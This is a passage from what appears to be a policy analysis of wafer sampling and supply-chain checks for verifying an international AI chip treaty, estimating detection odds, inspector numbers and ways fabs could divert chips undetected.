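This assumes that the test is equally likely to recognise every diverted wafer. But a test with 50% sensitivity could always recognise one accelerator design and never another. A violator who knew this would make only the second design, and a larger sample would not help. The relevant sensitivity is therefore the one against the design or disguise that works best for the violator.

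A treaty body could measure how reliably inspectors recognise accelerator wafers by planting some among ordinary ones and asking inspectors to find them. If they found all 59 of 59 planted wafers of one design, the body could be 95% confident that their sensitivity to that design was at least 95%. It would have to repeat the trial with small dies and with whatever disguises its own engineers could invent.

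### False alarms

A test will sometimes flag a legitimate wafer. The camera may misread a scratched surface, or the fab may have revised a product since inspectors made their reference picture. If this happens to one wafer in a thousand, 1,486 tests produce about 1.5 false alarms a month, and an honest fab has a 77% chance of at least one. A rule that stopped shipments whenever a wafer failed a test would stop an honest fab's shipments in most months.

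A single alarm would also be very weak evidence of cheating. Alarms are common whether or not the fab is cheating, so a government that initially saw a 10% chance that 200 wafers had been diverted should raise its estimate only to about 12% after at least one alarm.

Inspectors should therefore follow each alarm with a different kind of test. If the second test also wrongly flags one honest wafer in a thousand, and its errors are independent of the first test's, a wafer from an honest fab would fail both about once in 56 years. A wafer that failed both would raise the same government's suspicion from 10% to about 99%. If each test has 95% sensitivity, about 90% of the diverted wafers tested would fail both, so the monthly sample would grow to about 1,650.

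Measuring every wafer would produce more alarms, about 100 a month at the same error rate. Inspectors could resolve three or four a day with infrared photographs, without stopping production.

Honest mistakes in the records are harder to deal with. If a worker mislabels a production lot of declared accelerators, every physical test will confirm that the wafers are accelerators. Inspectors would then have to check whether the fab had ordinary orders for those wafers and whether the number of declared accelerators was short by the same amount. A treaty should give the operator a few days to explain such a case while the wafers stay locked up.

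### How many inspectors?

Shavit assumed that each inspector could do 1,000 checks a year at data centres. At that rate, checking the base case's 17,839 wafers a year would take about 18 inspectors.

| Testing plan for one fab | Wafers a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000-die goal, perfect test | 1,790 | 2 |
| 10,000-die goal, perfect test | 17,839 | 18 |
| 10,000-die goal, 80% sensitivity | 22,300 | 22 |
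| 10,000-die goal, 50% sensitivity | 35,700 | 36 |
| 10,000-die goal, non-AI wafers only, perfect test | 7,130 | 7 |
| 1,000-die goal, perfect test | 166,900 | 167 |

A thousand checks a year is only about four each working day. Shavit's inspector has to confirm a chip's serial number, read its logs and look for signs of tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site that receives the chips. Checking wafers could be much faster, because they are all in one place and automated transport can bring them to the camera. At ten minutes each, including handling, 17,839 wafers would take about 2,970 hours, less than a year's work for two people.

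Other parts of the job would take longer. Inspectors would have to work in a clean room without contaminating the wafers, maintain reference images for perhaps 100 products, investigate alarms, and check that the wafer in front of the camera was the one they had selected. The fab runs day and night, so it takes about five people to keep one inspector on duty at all times. With two on duty, a team would have about ten members even if the tests were quick. Between 10 and 20 inspectors per fab seems a reasonable estimate for the 10,000-die goal.

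TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm lines together start roughly 470,000 wafers a month, according to estimates for late 2025 and 2026. Testing the same 1.49% of them would take about 84 inspectors at Shavit's rate, less than a third of the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

### The cost of destroyed wafers

If every test were destructive, the wafers would cost far more than the inspectors. At $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for 3 nm, destroying 1,486 wafers a month would cost about $30 million, or $357 million a year. Eighteen inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $5.4 million a year. The fab's total output would be worth about $2 billion a month, so the fab would lose about 1.5% of its revenue.

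Customers would lose more than the price of the wafers, because a fab with full order books needs about three months to replace each one. If inspectors took only non-AI wafers, they would destroy 594 a month, or about 356,000 phone processors at 600 good dies per wafer.

If photographs were the routine test, the fab would lose almost nothing. Even if inspectors sent a whole wafer to be destroyed in a laboratory for every false alarm in the monthly sample, the fab would lose about 18 wafers a year, worth $360,000. Inspectors could reduce that loss by waiting until the wafer has been sawn and taking one die, which for a phone processor would cost about $33. But they would have to watch the cutting, or the operator could hand them a die from a different wafer.

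## What would wafer sampling miss however large the sample?

Inspectors could test every wafer on the base-case fab's list and still miss two kinds of cheating. The operator might run wafers that are not on the list, or report good accelerator dies as faulty and keep them. Hiding one good die from each declared accelerator wafer would give the operator about 60,000 dies a month, and every wafer would still pass an identity check. To close these gaps, inspectors would need their own counters on the lithography machines and would have to see every rejected die destroyed. Counting memory and packages elsewhere in the supply chain would also help, but the count would have to be accurate to about 0.1% to reveal 10,000 hidden dies in a month.

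Figures without a named source are again calculations from the base case.

### Wafers that are not on the list

Suppose a violator diverts D wafers and keeps a share u of them off the list. Inspectors can then find only the other D(1 − u). If they chose a sample size that would miss all D wafers with probability β when every wafer is listed, the true probability of a miss rises to β<sup>1−u</sup>. The table applies this to 200 diverted wafers.

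| Share unlisted (u) | Diverted wafers on the list | Chance of detection with 1,486 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 95% | 1,486 |
| 50% | 100 | 78% | about 2,950 |
| 90% | 20 | 26% | about 13,900 |
| 99% | 2 | 3% | about 77,600 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

Inspectors can make up for a few unlisted wafers with a larger sample, but the violator chooses u, and inspectors can't estimate it from the sample. A fab that keeps all its diverted wafers off the list produces the same clean results as an honest fab.

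The nuclear record suggests that determined violators work outside the declared inventory. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out. The IAEA did investigate what turned out to be secret nuclear sites in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Inspections may have deterred diversion from declared sites, or secret sites may have been more attractive. Either way, if a treaty's inspectors sampled only listed wafers, they would repeat the early IAEA's mistake of concentrating on what states had declared.

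### Where does a fab end?

A wafer can also be missing from the list because it officially belongs to another building. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two fabs of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, that are joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. For production purposes they are effectively one fab, but American export controls applied to them separately. One building, which worked on advanced chips, was on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The other officially ran only older processes and could import many more machines.

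Patel and his co-authors clearly believe that the two buildings share equipment, though the bridge shows only that they could. They also point to a start-up linked to Huawei that was building across the street from a listed chip maker, and to a new fab next to SMIC.

If only one of the SMIC buildings were declared under a chip treaty, an operator could start wafers in the other and send them over the bridge for the layers that needed the better machines. Those wafers would not appear on the declared building's list of starts. If inspectors saw them pass through, the operator might say that they belonged to another plant and were outside the inspection.

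The American government responded in December 2024 with a warning to equipment suppliers (Federal Register, 2024). If a bridge, tunnel or other link connects a building to one that makes advanced chips, suppliers must treat the two as a single facility unless an official opinion clears them. A treaty could borrow this rule, but it would miss buildings with no physical link, even though a truck could carry sealed wafer carriers between them. TSMC already sends wafers to other fabs for some layers. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that rules for individual companies can't keep pace with China's construction of fabs and its complex corporate structures. Patel and colleagues would treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

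Sampling would work better if the list were defined by the wafer's route. The declared site would then include every building where a wafer undergoes a production step, whoever owns it.

### One good die from every wafer

In the 2026 product mix, about 60,000 of the base-case fab's monthly wafers are for AI. Suppose they all carry accelerators, and the fab reports 49 usable dies per wafer when there are 50. It then hides 60,000 dies a month, four times as many as it could hide by relabelling wafers with a 5% chance of escaping a 1% sample. Hiding 60,000 dies by relabelling would mean disguising 1,200 wafers, and a 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

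The true figure would be somewhat lower, because some AI wafers carry other chips, but it would grow with the AI share. In the 2027 mix, one die per wafer comes to 86,000 dies a month. The shift towards AI therefore makes false scrap easier, even though it makes relabelling harder.

The fab's reported yield would fall from 79.4% to 77.8%. An increase in defect density from 0.100 to 0.109 per square centimetre would have the same effect, and both densities are within the range that TSMC gave for its 5 nm process in 2020. A violator who wanted only 10,000 dies a month would take one from every sixth wafer, which would look like an increase in defect density from 0.100 to about 0.1015.

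Inspectors could miss the loss because they don't know what the average yield should be. Yields change as engineers fix problems, and a new product can start well below the yield it later reaches, so the first months of a new accelerator's production would be the best time to hide dies. Chance alone would not hide the loss, because if defects fell at random, the average number of good dies per wafer over 60,000 wafers would vary by only about a hundredth of a die from month to month.

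The operator can do the same with whole wafers. If it falsely reports 200 declared accelerator wafers as broken or badly processed, it loses 0.33% of its declared accelerator output and gains 10,000 dies.

Chip designers already worry about similar cheating. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) warns that an untrusted factory or testing company may sell rejected chips as genuine without the designer's knowledge. One remedy it mentions, Secure Split Test, keeps chips locked until the designer has seen the test results and unlocked those that passed. This protects a designer from a dishonest fab, but it would not help against a state that controlled both the designer and the fab, unless the treaty body held the keys.

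### Could outside estimates expose the missing chips?

Published estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in mid-2026 differ by about 25,000 wafers a month, or roughly 15%. A diversion of 200 wafers is 0.2% of the base-case fab's output, so the estimates would have to be about 75 times more precise to reveal it.

False scrap is even harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's range for yields at advanced nodes is 50–85%. Hiding one die per wafer lowers the reported yield by 1.6 percentage points, and hiding 10,000 dies a month lowers it by less than 0.3. Estimates based on revenue would miss both unlisted wafers, which bring in no declared revenue, and false scrap, because a customer who buys whole wafers pays for the faulty dies too.

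Counting chips after they reach their owners doesn't yet make up for what wafer sampling misses. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 4.5 million AI chips remain untraced, and ten thousand hidden accelerators would be only 0.2% of that total.

Intelligence agencies may have much better estimates of a foreign fab's output than the public does, but they probably could not measure it to within 0.2% without someone inside the fab.

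### How accurate would a count have to be?

Inspectors inside the supply chain can compare two totals that ought to match, such as the memory delivered to packaging plants and the memory in finished accelerators. Even at an honest company the totals will differ a little because of miscounts and losses. Let σ be the standard deviation of that difference, and suppose that the errors follow a bell curve. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to ignore any difference below 1.645σ. For a 95% chance of exceeding that level, the hidden amount must be another 1.645σ above it. The smallest diversion they can reliably detect is therefore

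hidden amount ≈ 3.29σ

The table shows what 10,000 hidden dies would add to several monthly counts. The figures are based on 60,000 declared accelerator wafers and one die per package. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 package has room for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the main version uses five.

| Monthly count | Normal total | Effect of 10,000 hidden dies | Share of total | Largest σ that reveals them |
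|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 61 wafers |
| Rejected accelerator dies | 780,000 | 10,000 | 1.3% | 3,040 dies |
| Packages | 3 million | 10,000 | 0.33% | 3,040 packages |
| Memory stacks | 15 million | 50,000 | 0.33% | 15,200 stacks |

Counting wafer starts can reveal only unlisted wafers, and counting rejected dies can reveal only false scrap. Counting packages and memory stacks could reveal both, as well as relabelled wafers, because every hidden die needs a package and memory however it left the fab.

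### Blank wafers and machine records

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict to control chip production. Inspectors could count the blank wafers a fab receives and compare the total with its declared wafer starts. Wafers are easy to count exactly, so an error of 61 in 100,000 seems achievable in theory.

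Counting blank wafers would catch a careless violator but probably not a state. Fabs use some blanks to test and adjust their machines, and these never become products. If the base-case fab used 20,000 a month this way, the operator could hide 200 by claiming to have used 1% more. It might also get blanks from an older fab, since many older plants use 300 mm wafers too.

Machine records are much stronger evidence if inspectors collect them themselves. Baker suggests placing instruments on either the chip-making machines or their power systems. Power measurements would be too crude, because 200 extra wafers would raise electricity use by at most about 0.2%, which the fab's normal variation would hide. A sealed reader on each lithography machine could instead record the serial number engraved on every wafer that passes through. An accelerator wafer has to go through these machines dozens of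 times, so the readers would give inspectors a complete list that did not come from the operator. They could then sample from that list, and u would fall to zero for any wafer that used the monitored machines.

A violator might engrave the same number on two wafers, one listed and one not. The readers would then record that number twice at each layer. Engineers in honest fabs also print some layers twice, when they strip off a badly aligned pattern and redo it. But a single wafer would hardly ever need this at every layer, so inspectors could easily spot the duplicated numbers.

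The readers may be easiest to install on the newest machines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that leading-edge fabs use, so it could build the readers in before delivery. Older lithography machines come from several suppliers, and a determined fab can make fairly advanced chips with them. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared machines, since a wafer processed only on those would never pass a reader.

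### Watching the exits

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. Inspectors stayed at the exits of former missile plants. According to Scher and colleagues, they could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not go inside the trucks or the plants.

This is harder with chips because they are so small. Two hundred wafers weigh about 25 kg, too little to notice by weighing a truck. If the site also cuts its own wafers, the 10,000 good dies would take up about six litres before packing, so a few people could carry them out in bags. Inspectors would have to scan people and personal belongings as well as freight. Baker would also check incoming deliveries for undeclared machines and machine parts.

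Whole wafers are easier to control. The base-case fab ships about 4,000 carriers a month, or roughly 130 a day, and inspectors could count the wafers in every one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses security processors that a treaty might require alongside each AI chip, and proposes independent testing of every processor and tamper-evident packaging for shipments between facilities. Similar seals could keep wafers from disappearing between the fab and the packaging plant.

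A count of wafers leaving the fab has to include where they go. Between February 2021 and October 2022, GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, used its ordinary shipping system to send nearly 5,700 wafers to a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. That is roughly 280 wafers a month, more than enough for the 10,000-die diversion. According to TechPowerUp, GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error and reported the 74 shipments itself.

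Even if wafers go to the declared customer, that customer may be buying them for someone else. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies, although export controls barred it from buying them. Inspectors would therefore need to track declared accelerators until they are installed.

### Checking the rejected dies

If the fab falsely rejected 10,000 good dies in a month, those dies would make up 1.3% of about 790,000 rejects. Inspectors who retested 240 rejects at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one good die. If the fab hid one die per wafer, about 40 retests would give the same chance. Inspectors would have to retest the dies before the wafers were cut, or the operator could replace the good dies with faulty ones from elsewhere.

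However, one good die among the rejects would not prove cheating as a relabelled wafer does, because some dies pass one test and fail the next, and others work but run too slowly to sell. If 2% of honest rejects would pass a retest, that would be about 15,600 dies a month, more than the 10,000 hidden ones. Inspectors would then need to tell a rate of 2% from one of 3.2%. That takes about 1,800 retests for a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and inspectors would have to know the honest rate first.

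Destroying the rejects avoids this problem. Before the wafer is cut into separate dies, a laser controlled by inspectors could cut through every die that the fab marked as faulty. The operator would lose any good die that it falsely rejected, so inspectors would not need to know the true yield. With 60,000 accelerator wafers a month, the lasers would together have to process one wafer about every 44 seconds.

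The fab would want to keep a few rejects to find out what went wrong, and inspectors could store those under seal. The fab would also have to declare any partly working dies it planned to sell as a slower product. Inspectors would also need to collect the pieces of any wafers the fab reported as broken.

Wafer sampling can only detect dies that are still on the wafer. If the fab says that a die failed after cutting or during packaging, inspectors have to trace it through those later steps.

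### Counting memory and packages

The supply chain for high-bandwidth memory is narrow enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it for frontier accelerators, and that no other company matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield. If the three memory makers reported every stack they sold, inspectors could compare the total with the number of stacks in declared accelerators.

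That comparison could reveal 10,000 undeclared H100 packages only if its standard deviation were no more than about 15,200 stacks in 15 million, or 0.1%. Packaging losses alone are much larger. If 3% of packages failed and their memory was lost, the plant would lose 450,000 stacks a month. A violator could hide the 50,000 stacks used in the undeclared packages by reporting a failure rate of 3.3%. This is false scrap again, one step later in production, and inspectors would again have to count and destroy the failed packages.

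The check works better where declared production is smaller. If the fab declared 10,000 accelerator wafers a month instead of 60,000, its customers would need 2.5 million stacks. The 50,000 hidden stacks would be 2% of the total, and a check with an error of about 0.6% would reveal them.

Stockpiles are a more serious weakness. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* says Huawei built up 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C packages at about eight each. The Decoder gives the same total for China, with 11.4 million of the stacks coming from Samsung. Both reports seem to draw on SemiAnalysis, so they should count as one estimate. A violator could equip 10,000 hidden H100s with 0.4% of such a stockpile. Unless inspectors had counted the stockpile when the treaty began, they could not detect the loss from records of new sales.

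Memory can also travel inside other products. ChinaTalk describes how a packaging company combined Samsung memory with a cheap logic chip so that the memory could enter China despite a ban on exporting it by itself. A buyer could then try to recover the memory and use it in an accelerator. Anyone counting stacks at the memory makers would have to follow each one into the finished product, and perhaps check that it stayed there.

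Still, memory is worth tracking because it is scarce. Epoch AI calls it the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. A company short of memory can divert stacks to hidden accelerators only by making fewer declared ones, and its customers might notice the shortage.

American export controls are also starting to use packaging plants as a second checkpoint. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule effective from 19 November 2026 requires licences for transfers of certain advanced chips by both fabs and packaging companies, unless the chip's designer has approved or authorised status. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* adds that a low transistor count and a lack of high-bandwidth memory would no longer be enough to clear a chip. A treaty would need similar caution, because some accelerators use other kinds of memory and a count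 of high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

These checks are most convincing when different companies in different countries keep the records. The operator of a fab in Taiwan would have trouble persuading a Korean memory maker to falsify its sales records. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's effort to build domestic capacity at every step, including logic chips, memory and packaging. A state that controlled all of these could falsify the records so that the totals agreed, and inspectors would have to verify each plant separately.

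### People who know

Whistleblowers can reveal unlisted wafers and wafers falsely reported as scrap equally well. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and include chip production among the subjects these methods could cover.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people have to know about the scheme. If, for illustration, each of them has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten people, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. Falsifying test results might involve only a few engineers, but packaging the dies and running them in a secret data centre would involve many more people. The chance of a report would be lower if people were afraid, especially in an authoritarian state, or if workers at one step didn't know what happens at the next.

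Baker found that tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the IAEA began investigating secret nuclear facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. None of the four investigations began mainly through the agency's ordinary inspection procedures.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it quickly. The IAEA's older agreements required 24 hours' notice for some inspections, and a newer protocol cut this to two hours or less. At a fab, even two hours would be enough to send eight carriers across a bridge. Inspectors would need to be on site already and have the right to stop wafers from moving as soon as a credible report arrived.
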